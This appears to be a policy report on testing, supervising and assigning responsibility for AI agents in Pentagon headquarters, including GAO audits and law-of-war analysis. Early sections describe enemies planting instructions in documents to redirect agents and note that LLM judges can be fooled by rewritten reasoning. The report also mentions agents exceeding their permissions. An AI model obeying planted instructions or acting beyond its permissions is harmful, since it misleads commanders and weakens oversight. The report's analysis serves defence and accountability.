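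Armies have long planted false information, such as dummy tanks, that can deceive human analysts as well as agents. Planted instructions can also change how an agent treats everything else it reads. An agent that accepted an instruction to disregard reports from one sector would leave out true information, and the commander would see only a shorter list of options. If the agent stored the instruction in memory or passed it to sub-agents, the effect would outlast the original document. The same text might also work on the agents at every headquarters that used the same model.

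An enemy can try many times to plant an instruction that the agent will obey. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent obeys one planted instruction in 1,000 and the enemy plants 1,000 of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 63%. In practice the attempts aren't independent, because a wording that fails once will probably fail again and one that works may work repeatedly. An enemy with access to the same commercial model could test wordings beforehand to find ones that work.

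METR's and Epoch's scores do not show the real rate, because the tests used tasks in which nobody was trying to mislead the agent. Even a measured rate for a civilian agent would be of little use to a headquarters unless the testers also reported how many attempts the attacker had and whether the attacker could adapt after each failure. The agent's permissions matter just as much. An agent that only reads and summarises can mislead an officer, but one that can also send orders or change stock records can act on the enemy's instruction before the officer sees anything.

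### From civilian tests to a headquarters

Civilian results are a fair guide to the Pentagon's office agents, which use similar models for similar paperwork, but a weaker guide to command work. METR spends part of each evaluation choosing and adjusting the software around the model, because a poor set-up causes failures unrelated to the model's ability. A military agent would have different tools, such as map services and logistics databases, and the same model could do better or worse with them.

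Classified data is another difference, since the model will not have seen it in training. Two computer games offer a little evidence on how much that matters. Epoch had models play *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game that has been online for nearly a decade, and its 2026 sequel. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, but the result suggests that the model did more than recall advice from the internet. Top human players win about 95% of games at that setting. Neither game has an opponent who studies the model's habits and exploits them, as an enemy would.

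Most of the detailed evidence on how agents behave is about Claude, which the government ordered off federal systems in February. Anthropic's disclosures are of little use for estimating how often the Gemini, ChatGPT or Grok models on GenAI.mil would exceed their permissions. It would be a mistake to prefer those models only because their developers have published fewer embarrassing figures.

The target of fielding new models within 30 days leaves some time for testing if the tests already exist. METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation of about 1,000 runs, and spends much of that time repairing faults and checking suspicious results by hand. To detect a rise in out-of-bounds behaviour from 3% to 6% by the usual statistical standards, a command would need about 750 scenarios for each model, which is feasible. Writing those scenarios takes much longer than running them, and they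 would have to include realistic databases, planted messages and orders with limits. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish the upper limit of the model's abilities, because it did not have enough hard tasks ready. A command that starts writing its tests when a model is released will probably field the model before the tests are finished.

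## What testing can establish before and after fielding

A command that has its tests ready in time must still decide what a good result would prove. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing when it launched Agent Network. Richard and colleagues examined how much confidence such testing could justify and concluded that current methods cannot support a broad claim that an agent will behave in a headquarters as it did in its tests, but may support several narrower claims.

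### The weak part of an assurance case

An assurance case consists of claims about a system, evidence for them, and the argument that links the two. For a water pump that an army wants to use in the desert, the claim might be that it will deliver 100 litres a minute at 45°C, and the evidence that 20 pumps did so for a week in a heated chamber. The argument is that the chamber resembles the desert and that the army will receive pumps of the same design as those tested. The second point needs little support, because a pump's design does not change between testing and use.

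A planning agent is harder to test. Suppose testers give it 200 supply problems and it writes a workable plan for 190 of them. To conclude that it will do about as well in a headquarters, they must assume that it will face similar problems, read similar sources, use the same tools and start from the same memory. But in service the agent picks many of its own sources, gains new tools and builds up notes from earlier work, so its 95% success rate in the test may be a poor prediction of how well it will do there.

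A test office can therefore complete every required test honestly and still produce only the appearance of assurance. Richard and colleagues also separate the testers' judgment from the decision to field a system, which someone else usually makes after also weighing need, cost and schedule. A commander could reasonably accept an agent on weak evidence if the alternative is worse, but should know that the evidence is weak.

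### Eight assumptions about the system under test

Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies. From these they extracted 240 testing practices, and they also interviewed a dozen specialists. They then worked out what the practices take for granted about the system under test, and compared those assumptions with seven properties of agents:

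- memory that lasts between sessions
- priorities that shift without an instruction
- a growing set of tools
- an open-ended range of actions
- freedom to choose sources
- variation that accumulates from step to step
- delegation to other agents

They found eight assumptions, in four groups, and concluded that agents weaken all of them.

| Group | What testers assume | What breaks the assumption |
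|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort possible behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | The agent combines actions in ways nobody listed |
| Specifiability | They know what kinds of input the system will receive | The agent decides what to read while it runs |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and systems is fixed before fielding | New databases, tools and sub-agents join later |
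| Stability | Repeated trials sample the same stable process | Each step depends on the last, and memory carries over between runs |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour while the software stays the same |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Parts that pass their own tests will behave predictably together | One agent's free-form text becomes another agent's input |
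| Supervisability | A person can understand the system and step in before harm occurs | The agent changes, or acts too fast and in too many places to follow |

An agent's choice of sources can make test results hard to interpret. Suppose testers want to know whether bad weather makes an agent's map of shipping less accurate, but the agent uses radar instead of aircraft in bad weather. If the map gets worse, the testers cannot easily tell whether the cause is the weather or the change of sources. The agent also decides which gaps in the map need filling, so it partly controls how complete the map is.

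The list of connected systems matters for authority as well as engineering. In one of the paper's scenarios, another ally joins a coalition's network of agents with its own rules of engagement and secrecy. For an engineer this adds one connection, but it also makes the certified list of systems outdated, along with the boundary that determined what each nation was answerable for.

Shifts in an agent's objectives are harder still to test for. If an agent moves fuel from one brigade to another, the order looks the same whether the agent responded correctly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent. Researchers have proposed measures of this kind of drift, but none is an accepted standard.

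On composability, Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which two models that each complied with fewer than 3% of harmful requests produced unsafe output 43% of the time when an attacker used them in combination. The experiment shows that passing separate tests is weak evidence about a combined system, though the 43% figure does not carry over to a headquarters, which would connect its agents for a different purpose.

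### Two reassignments that look alike

One scenario concerns an agent that tracks which units are available and proposes new tasks for them.

1. The agent proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another.
2. It also proposes a new task for the unit screening the main attack, whose job is to detect the enemy early and give warning. The move would take effect an hour before the attack begins.
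3. The tester uses a standard method called equivalence partitioning, which sorts cases into classes that the software should handle in the same way. Both proposals name a real unit and a valid task, so both go into the class "unit reassignments".
4. The tester checks one example from the class. If it happens to be the maintenance unit, the result looks fine and the tester marks the class as covered.
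5. In service the agent makes the other kind of proposal. If the commander accepts it, the main attack goes in unscreened when it is most vulnerable.

Testing one input from each group of similar inputs works well for ordinary software. A form that accepts ages from 18 to 65 will treat 30 and 40 alike, so testing one of them is enough. But two reassignments in the same format can differ in how dangerous they are, because the danger depends on the plan and the time of day.

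Larger samples only slowly improve the chance of seeing a rare, dangerous decision. Suppose, for illustration, that one reassignment in 50 would leave another unit exposed. A tester who checks ten at random has an 82% chance of seeing none of the dangerous ones, and would need to check about 150 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

A better approach is to sort the reassignments by consequence and decide which ones need a commander's permission. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent otherwise exercises whatever authority its tools allow. Testers can check whether the agent stays within its limits only after those limits are set.

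### A picture that changes between watches

The shared maritime picture is the paper's best example of evidence going out of date unnoticed. An agent combines reports from ships, aircraft and allies into one map, which each watch of officers hands to the next. The vessel in the following steps is invented.

1. During the evening watch, radar follows a small vessel until it passes behind an island. The vessel had kept to a fishing route, so the agent infers that it is a trawler going home and stores "trawler, returning to port".
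2. At midnight a new officer takes over the map. The radar positions and the agent's guess appear in the same form, so the officer cannot tell which of them came from a sensor.
3. An hour later a vessel appears on the other side of the island. The agent matches it to the stored trawler and does not ask an aircraft to look. Its guess has now reduced the chance that anyone will discover the mistake.
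4. The next day the test office reviews its records. The model, the software version and the tools are the ones it certified, so no rule calls for a new test.

The agent had none of this memory during the original tests. It may now be acting on weeks of its own conclusions, though the office's records describe the system as unchanged. Wiping the memory at every watch would restore the tested condition, but it would also remove the continuity the navy bought the system for.

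Human officers also pass on guesses as facts, but a relieving officer can ask a colleague, "Did you actually see it?" Developers can make that question answerable for an agent by having it record, when it stores each item, whether the item is an observation or an inference, along with the source and time. Richard and colleagues say that systems rarely record this. These labels would help the officer judge the map, but the old test results would still be out of date.

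### Narrower claims that testers could support

Testing an agent requires a bounded description of its mission. "This agent supports planning" is too broad to test, but "This agent drafts resupply options for one brigade, using four named databases, and cannot issue orders" is more manageable. Developers of self-driving cars already specify the roads, weather and speeds in which a car should operate, then test a sample of those conditions. Richard and colleagues warn that a battle is much harder to describe in advance, and the enemy has a reason to push the agent outside its limits. A commander short of staff may also push the agent beyond those limits.

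**Correctness over the whole trajectory.** In the river-crossing example, a tester who saw only the finished plans might pass them all. Reading the whole trajectory could show that the agent had relied on an old report about the ford.

Reading every step takes so long that testers may want to use a second language model as a judge. Such judges are not yet reliable enough to certify anything. In the first benchmark that compared judges of agent trajectories with expert ratings, no judge did well on every kind of task. Another study found that rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, could raise a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues think these judges are better suited to finding cases that a person should examine.

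**Constraints enforced while the agent runs.** A separate program can check each action the model tries to take with a tool and block any that breaks a rule. One rule might be that no screening unit changes task within six hours of an attack without the commander's approval. The claim that such a rule is enforced is probably the most useful of the narrower claims for high-stakes work, because testers can check it without predicting everything the model might propose.

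The checker still depends on its data. If the database does not list a unit as part of the screen, the checker will let the agent move it. Many important instructions, such as "protect the main effort", are also too vague to turn into rules that software can apply.

Testers can give an agent the same task many times, with the same model, tools and starting memory, and record how much its behaviour varies. Without that baseline, they cannot tell a real change from the usual variation. Suppose an agent recommends the safer of two routes in 70 of 100 runs before fielding and in 60 of 100 runs three months later. That difference could easily arise by chance. With 400 runs each time, the same drop from 70% to 60% would be strong evidence that the agent had changed.

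Research on groups of agents often fails to account for variation between runs. Richard and colleagues cite a review of ten recent designs for coordinating agents. For seven of them, the reported effects were smaller than that variation.

Approval to use an agent could lapse after a fixed period, or when the agent receives a new model or tool, unless a named official renews it. Testers could check whether memory has changed the agent's behaviour by giving a sample of live tasks to a frozen copy of the certified version and comparing its work with that of the agent in service.

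Nobody yet knows how large a difference should trigger a retest. If the threshold is too low, testers will spend their time on harmless variation, and if it is too high, the agent may drift a long way before anyone acts. The Pentagon's aim of fielding new models within 30 days of release makes it harder to keep test evidence current, because most new models would invalidate at least part of it.

### Limits of the study

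Richard and colleagues used public documents, so they may have missed classified programmes that have already solved some of these problems. Public documents also tend to describe formal procedures better than the informal skill of experienced testers. The interviews could have corrected for this, but the researchers chose the interviewees through personal contacts.

The paper also did not test any agents. It inferred the problems from the properties of agents and from descriptions of the methods, and many of its remedies come from early research that nobody has tried in a headquarters. The inference is strong in some cases. For example, a software version number clearly does not record what an agent has stored in memory, though only experiments can show how much that memory changes the agent's decisions. The paper does not report how many of the 240 practices depend on each assumption, so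 testers cannot use it to decide which problem to fix first.

The largest gap is in testing supervision. The paper describes why supervision is difficult but does not assess how testers could show that it works, because that requires experiments with people, like the West Point study, and a stable measure of the agent's own performance. A command could therefore follow every recommendation in the paper and still not know whether its officers would catch a bad plan, even though human oversight is half of what the Pentagon promises for these systems.

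### Audits of the testing offices

Three audits published in 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) suggest that the Pentagon has too few people to apply better testing methods.

#### The responsible-AI office

The Pentagon calls its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI". In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October, officials say the job of the division that runs the programme is to build trust through testing and monitoring, and also to remove policy barriers to adoption. Oliverio reported that the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

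EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) also reports that officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the vacancies while the Pentagon was restructuring it. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished. The council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter specifying how often it should meet.

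GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three did not know. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's responsible-AI principles. Ten projects are too few to represent the department's 378 or more, and the survey took place in summer 2025, before GenAI.mil and Agent Network existed. Still, the uncertainty about monitoring is a concern for agents, because some evidence about them can come only from use.

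The Pentagon agreed by email to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing. Both recommendations were still open in late October.

#### The operational test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation leads the Pentagon's independent office for checking whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), it had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, and the order reduced the total to 30. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the total had risen to 45 by January 2026.

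The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, so the cuts do not explain the whole drop. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about two to nearly four. Staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults.

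Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the units lost by the Pentagon's testing office included one that had handled emerging technologies. In February the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes in a fast-track purchasing scheme, and staff feared the military services could use the scheme to avoid testing. However, the office built up its new cyber and space units faster than most of its other teams.

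Hegseth said in his 2025 order that the cuts would save $300 million a year and remove redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon gave GAO only technical comments on the audit. By May, the testing office had missed a deadline to report to Congress on the effects of the cuts. In June, it was analysing its own staffing and workload.

GAO found a risk but no confirmed case of the reorganisation causing a faulty weapon to reach troops. This supports Hegseth's case, but a smaller test office is also less likely to find such a weapon. The individual services do much of the testing themselves, but William LaPlante, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that the Air Force's own test centre may lack the influence to get a problem fixed. The independent office's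 annual report, by contrast, attracts attention from Congress and the press.

#### Buying AI without written requirements

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examines 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Pentagon, and draws on interviews with officials at a fifth. Officials at all five had difficulty deciding how to test AI before and after buying it. Staff at NIST, the US standards agency, said no universal AI tests exist because the systems vary so much.

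The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements, because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. Officials at the intelligence agency that manages part of the programme later found they could not hold suppliers to account for some of their work. This is relevant to the dispute over who should have spotted the stale record behind the Minab strike. However, the audit does not establish what the contracts required in 2026, and officials said they had made each new contract more specific.

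Maven's managers also gave several companies small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger purchases, a practice that buyers of agents could copy. But the Pentagon had no policy requiring officials to collect such lessons, so another office could easily repeat Maven's early mistake. GAO recommended creating such a policy, and the department agreed.

### The case for learning from use

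Slow testing also carries risks. While staff wait for a useful agent, they may miss a supply shortage that it would have found, and a long test programme may finish after the model is obsolete. In a November 2025 speech quoted by Defense News, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The CDAO similarly describes its approach as taking "calculated risks" to deliver technology in stages.

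The best argument for early fielding is that use exposes faults that testers would not think to look for. Testers at a distant range would probably not know about the local code that misled the agent in the invented brigade example, while a mechanic might notice the error on the first day. Richard and colleagues agree that some evidence about agents can come only from service. In a review, GAO also urged the Pentagon to test weapons in repeated rounds, with continuing input from users. The Pentagon accepted seven of the review's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

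Use also produces far more trials than a test range can. Suppose an agent misreads one stock report in 500. A test of 100 reports would miss the fault 82% of the time. A headquarters that processes 200 reports a day would have a 94% chance of encountering the error at least once in a week. If staff notice only one such error in four, their chance of discovering the fault in the first week falls to about 50%. They would need about four weeks to reach 94%, and by then a new model may be ready to replace the one they have been learning about.

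Early fielding produces useful evidence only under certain conditions, the first of which is a full record of what the agent did. The log should include the model version, the sources the agent read, its tool calls and the state of its memory, so that investigators can trace an error to its cause. If the log also includes every outside response the agent received, investigators can replay the run later without touching live systems. The replay reproduces only what the log captured, which may not be everything that mattered.

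Someone must then read the records and pass on what they learn. Officials at the US disaster agency FEMA found that a model for assessing damage from aerial images had trouble telling different types of dwellings apart. According to GAO, they told the supplier but did not document the problem, so colleagues using the same contract elsewhere might not have known about it. A headquarters should also check a random sample of outputs that nobody has complained about, because complaints reveal only the errors people noticed.

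Rollback, the ability to return to an earlier version, is another condition. Restoring old software is fairly easy, but false information is harder to remove once an agent has passed it to sub-agents, written it into summaries and used it in plans. Damage can continue until every copy is corrected. A command also needs officers who can do the work by hand while the agent is offline, which is harder if it has already cut the staff the agent was meant to replace.

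A command should first field agents on tasks where it can tolerate the errors it hopes to discover. The Minab strike led Palantir to add a better check to its software, but only after about 120 children had died. Learning from errors after fielding is much easier to defend for spare-parts orders, where a typical mistake wastes some money and causes a delay.

An agent's success at low-stakes tasks does not by itself justify using it for high-stakes ones. Six months of accurate parts orders are little evidence of how an agent will handle false reports planted by an enemy. A command should require new evidence each time it considers giving an agent more responsibility, and should decide beforehand what result would make it stop. Army Cyber Command's gradual approach is the closest public example, although the command has not published its standard for loosening supervision.

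## Who answers for a command decision an agent shaped

An agent can pass its tests, stay within its limits and still help cause a wrongful death. Investigators would then have to decide who is responsible, under rules written for cases where a person looked at the evidence and made a choice. Those rules are harder to apply when the agent selected which evidence the person saw.

### The law of war

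Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of crimes that their subordinates commit. Prosecutors must show that the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or had reason to know about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Treaties differ on how much the commander must have known. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires only that the commander had information that pointed to the crime. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, also covers military commanders who "should have known", which can include those who never asked. The United States is a party to neither treaty, but it accepts the basic principle, and its military courts can punish a careless officer for dereliction of duty.

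The doctrine of command responsibility fits agents badly because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and software cannot commit a crime. If an agent prepares a misleading file and a commander orders a strike because of it, there may be no guilty subordinate for the commander to answer for. The commander's liability then depends on what he or she personally did and knew.

Additional Protocol I also requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not. The United States accepts a general duty to take feasible precautions, and UN investigators said it had breached the duty to verify at Minab.

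What is feasible depends partly on the equipment a headquarters has. If an officer can press one button to list the reports an agent rejected, checking them is feasible, and a commander who never does so has a weak defence. The commander can't check them if the software doesn't keep them. A military could therefore reduce its commanders' legal exposure by buying less transparent software, unless courts treat the choice of software as part of the duty. The protocol requires states to review the legality of any new "means or method of warfare", but lawyers could dispute whether a planning agent is one.

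Courts also judge commanders on the information they had at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of one charge, the destruction of northern Norway, because he had honestly believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue him. This rule is fair to people who must act under uncertainty, but when an agent assembles the information a commander receives, the commander's honest belief may depend on what the agent left out.

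### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires developers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. People who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must do so with appropriate care and within the law of war.

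Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the key phrase has no clear definition. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that the earlier version of the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The 2023 version kept that approach, though many people think the directive does one or the other.

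On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and required a review every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how he would protect American and allied troops from unintended harm during such a quick rewrite, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In late July, Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) still described the update as pending. No new text appeared to be public by early December. The Pentagon may have finished one without publishing it, so the 2023 version is the best available guide but may no longer be in force.

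Trump also wrote in his memorandum that commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" at every level of command. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that this places accountability within the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. But the provision appears in a paragraph on censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, and it makes commanders accountable only for "these obligations". A strike on the wrong building falls outside them and remains a matter for the law of war and military discipline.

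#### Why a staff agent may fall outside the directive

The 2023 directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", along with cyber capabilities and unarmed vehicles. An agent that drafts options carries no weapon, so a programme office could reasonably conclude that the directive does not apply to it.

A lawyer could read the directive differently and argue that a targeting agent and the missiles connected to it together form a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive's definition of such a weapon includes one that finds possible targets and points them out to an operator, who then selects among them. Under this reading, the agent's data sources would have to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", which would greatly help any officer who wanted to know what the agent had left out. But the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior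 review, so no senior official would have to approve the agent under that process.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system, including the software that merges sensor data and selects targets. This would close much of the gap. It could also slow fielding considerably, because the directive requires another senior review when changes to an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms take it outside the original approval. A new language model might well count as such a change, and Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their release.

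Even this broader definition would probably not cover the supply agent in the river-crossing example, because that agent selects no targets. It would also exclude most office agents, although their figures can determine which plan a commander chooses.

### New rules in Congress and at the UN

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write parts of the directive into law. Commanders would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to Liang, covered systems would need human supervision, a way to stop them, a manual fallback, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

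O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to nine. They write that the provision would effectively override Trump's order to revise the directive. A law would be harder to weaken, because a defence secretary can rewrite a directive but not a law.

The House committee approved a shorter version that leaves more to the Pentagon. It calls for an updated policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems, and the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print* also lists a programme for reporting AI incidents. Liang described the Senate rules' path through Congress as uncertain. The rules might not cover a staff agent, depending on the bill's definitions. If they did, the record of target-selection logic would be especially useful. The previous year's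 defence act already requires a standard way to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. That could help investigators establish what officials knew about a model before they fielded it.

International rules are further away. Government experts have negotiated for years over lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. Davidovic notes that every version of their draft text has referred to human judgment or control. In November 2026 governments decided to start drawing up rules, but the United States and Russia have resisted binding ones.

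The draft under negotiation in December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" over lethal autonomous weapons. Even if adopted in full, it could still leave out an agent that prepares the evidence for a human decision. A separate international commission, GC-REAIM, considers the whole life cycle of a military AI system and warns that human judgment may erode in decisions about force. Its report fits staff agents better, but it is only guidance.

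### Davidovic's case against agents in the kill chain

Davidovic argues in five steps that some agents cannot satisfy these demands for human judgment, no matter how carefully an officer reviews the final product.

1. Nearly everyone who proposes rules for military AI wants human judgment somewhere in the process. Their reasons differ and include safety, tracing responsibility, human dignity and stable institutions.
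2. To serve any of those purposes, a person's judgment must help to explain and justify the outcome in ordinary language. It is not enough that the attack would not have happened without that person's approval.
3. Two things mainly explain why forces hit one target and not another: the intentions behind the mission, and the data about the possible targets and the weapons available.
4. An agent that merges data or manages a battle reshapes both.
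5. Human judgment therefore no longer does enough to explain the outcome, and these agents cannot meet the requirement.

The fourth step rests on four features of agents. An agent takes initiative, for example by choosing when to consult a person. It interprets reports and rules in a way that users cannot fully inspect. It pursues goals, so it can break an order such as "maintain air superiority over sector 7" into smaller tasks and reorder them when a new aircraft appears on radar. It also has memory, so it may treat two situations differently even though they look identical to an officer, who cannot tell whether the agent remembered something useful or made a mistake.

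One of three objections Davidovic considers is that people already exercise judgment when they design and test the agent. She accepts that people need not make every decision, but replies that their judgment can be too remote from the outcome to explain it. An agent that changes its plan as events unfold may do something that neither its developer nor its commander intended.

Another objection is that people could supervise the agent in real time. Davidovic thinks the agent makes too many choices too quickly for this, so the supervisors would need a second agent to help them. They would then be judging whether the monitoring worked rather than whether a building was a lawful target. She leaves open whether that kind of supervision could be enough.

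The last objection is the Pentagon's usual defence, that a person makes the final decision. Davidovic compares the commander to a prosecutor. A police officer gives the prosecutor evidence that the suspect was near a murder and owned the type of gun used, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor signs the wrongful charge, but the main reason it happens is that the officer left out the video.

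The example is persuasive about the weakness of a final signature, but it also exposes a problem with the argument, because the police officer is a person and human judgment still explains the charge. Commanders have always relied on staff who decide what to leave out. When an agent does this instead, investigators may find nobody who made the decision and could explain it. Davidovic's argument is therefore more convincing about responsibility than about safety. An agent that missed fewer important reports than a human staff would make attacks safer, even though it displaced more human judgment.

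The agent's design also affects how much judgment it displaces. An agent that ranks 600 reports and lets an analyst open any of them displaces less than one that delivers a single page. Davidovic limits the conclusion to some agents, mainly those that merge data or manage battles where lives are at stake, but offers no measure of how much displacement is too much.

Davidovic says that using these agents on the battlefield cannot be justified for the foreseeable future, but rejects a ban as unrealistic because militaries and industry are already adopting them. Wide civilian use does not by itself rule out a ban, since states have agreed not to use chlorine as a weapon even though factories and waterworks everywhere use it. Verification is a greater obstacle, because an inspector could identify a chlorine shell but might struggle to tell whether an agent or an analyst had assembled a target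 file.

Instead of a ban, she proposes four steps:

- Stop treating human judgment as the main safeguard where it cannot work.
- Develop new tests, including tests of people and agents working together.
- Require stronger controls, including some parts of the orchestrator that no language model interprets.
- Set limits on how far human judgment can be from the outcome, according to the purpose it is supposed to serve.

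The first step conflicts with the Senate bill, which centres on "ultimate human responsibility". Congress could reconcile the two by pairing that responsibility with controls that work even when an officer misses an error.

### Agents as subordinates

Nichols agrees that an agent cannot answer for its actions but draws a more hopeful conclusion. He writes that a person ordered into a post becomes answerable for it but an agent does not, so the commander must own every authority and risk. He wants the Pentagon to place agents under human commanders, qualify them on real missions and run them on models that units control. Commanders would state their intent and build trust by watching how the agents perform when they lose contact with headquarters.

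His experience comes from a hobby, running agents in his basement that look for underpriced computer hardware and try to buy it before resellers do. This may have taught him a good deal about writing clear instructions, but a bad purchase costs some money and doesn't kill anyone. His experience is also weak evidence of how agents perform when an enemy is trying to deceive them.

Nichols's rule has the advantage that a commander cannot blame the software. An officer who expects to answer for an agent's mistakes also has a reason to limit its work. That reason is weaker if the officer has little choice about using the agent, and Hegseth's plan to tie funding to use will pressure commands to use agents. An inquiry would be easier if the unit ran its own copy of the model, because it could keep the copy unchanged, save its records and repeat the failed task.

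The comparison with human subordinates works for delegation, but less well once something has gone wrong. A commander who gives a difficult job to an untrained lieutenant is partly to blame for the result, and so is a commander who gives one to an untested agent.

An investigator can ask a human analyst why a report was missing, compare the answer with other witnesses' accounts and charge the analyst with lying. An agent will also answer, but its explanation may be plausible without describing what caused the omission, so the saved record of its run is better evidence.

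A human analyst may also lose rank or go to prison, which can deter others and give victims some sense of justice. Nobody can punish an agent that way. Its developers can retrain or withdraw it, which may prevent more accidents than punishing one analyst would because the correction can reach every copy, but neither step makes anyone answer for the deaths.

Soldiers must refuse clearly unlawful orders. Developers can train a model to refuse some requests, but the model may misjudge what is lawful, and the Pentagon wants fewer restrictions, as its "any lawful use" clause reflects. A commander needs an agent that refuses only the orders it should, because disobedience can also be dangerous, as it was in the simulations by Xu and colleagues.

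An agent that qualifies on real missions in March may be running on a new model by June, whereas a lieutenant would still be the same person. A commander who is responsible for every risk would need the power to reject the new model until the agent had qualified again.

### Too little blame or too much

One danger is what philosophers call a "responsibility gap". Drinkall traces the term to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias and describes it as a situation in which people and machines share a task in ways that obscure who is responsible. A developer may not know how a headquarters will use an agent, and the commander cannot predict what the agent will leave out. If harm results, both contributed to it, but neither had enough knowledge and control to deserve full blame.

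The opposite danger is that someone is blamed for a failure they may have had little control over. Davidovic cites a 2019 paper in which Madeleine Elish called this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

The gap and the crumple zone can both occur after the same accident. Nichols's rule formally closes the gap because there is always a commander to blame, but it makes the crumple zone more likely if that commander lacked the time or information to intervene. A fairer rule would hold commanders responsible for the choices they actually had, such as which tasks to delegate, what limits to set and how to respond to known faults.

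The responsibility gap concerns individuals. Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever officer or program made the mistake, and may owe compensation. States often avoid paying or admitting fault, but blaming an agent does not remove their legal responsibility.

### A strike on a compound

In this invented case, a militia has used a compound on the edge of a town as a drone workshop. An agent searches 600 reports and builds a target file from four of them: a drone video of trucks, two intercepted calls and an informant's account, all at least two weeks old. The day before, a patrol reported that the militia had left and displaced families had moved in, but the agent omits this report. The patrol had spelled the town's name differently, and a note in the agent's memory described the patrol's earlier reports as unreliable.

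A targeting officer operates the agent and spends four minutes on the file, one of 60 that day. The commander reads a one-page summary and approves the strike, which kills 19 civilians.

#### The commander

The commander knew what the summary said and that an agent had prepared it. He did not know about the patrol's report and believed the compound was a workshop, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove that he meant to attack civilians. However, he controlled the final decision and could have delayed it, since the compound was a fixed target. Everything in the file was at least two weeks old, so investigators could reasonably ask why he did not order a new drone flight. If the flight was feasible, he may have breached the duty to verify the target, and he could face discipline for negligence without being guilty of a war crime.

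His liability would increase sharply if his staff had reported three similar omissions the month before. He would then have known that the agent's files could leave out contrary evidence, and approving another file without a separate search would look reckless. Record-keeping has to be compulsory because cautious officials have a perverse reason to avoid recording an agent's errors, since the records could later prove what they knew.

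#### The operator

The targeting officer could have searched all 600 reports, but nothing on the screen prompted her to. She controlled the agent's instructions and decided whether to pass on the file. If local procedure required her to check for recent reports and she skipped that step, she could plausibly be charged with dereliction of duty. If her superiors expected her to clear 60 files a day, they set a pace that made careful checking unlikely, judging by the earlier arithmetic on review. Punishing only her would make her the crumple zone, the person who absorbs the blame for a failure that others helped cause.

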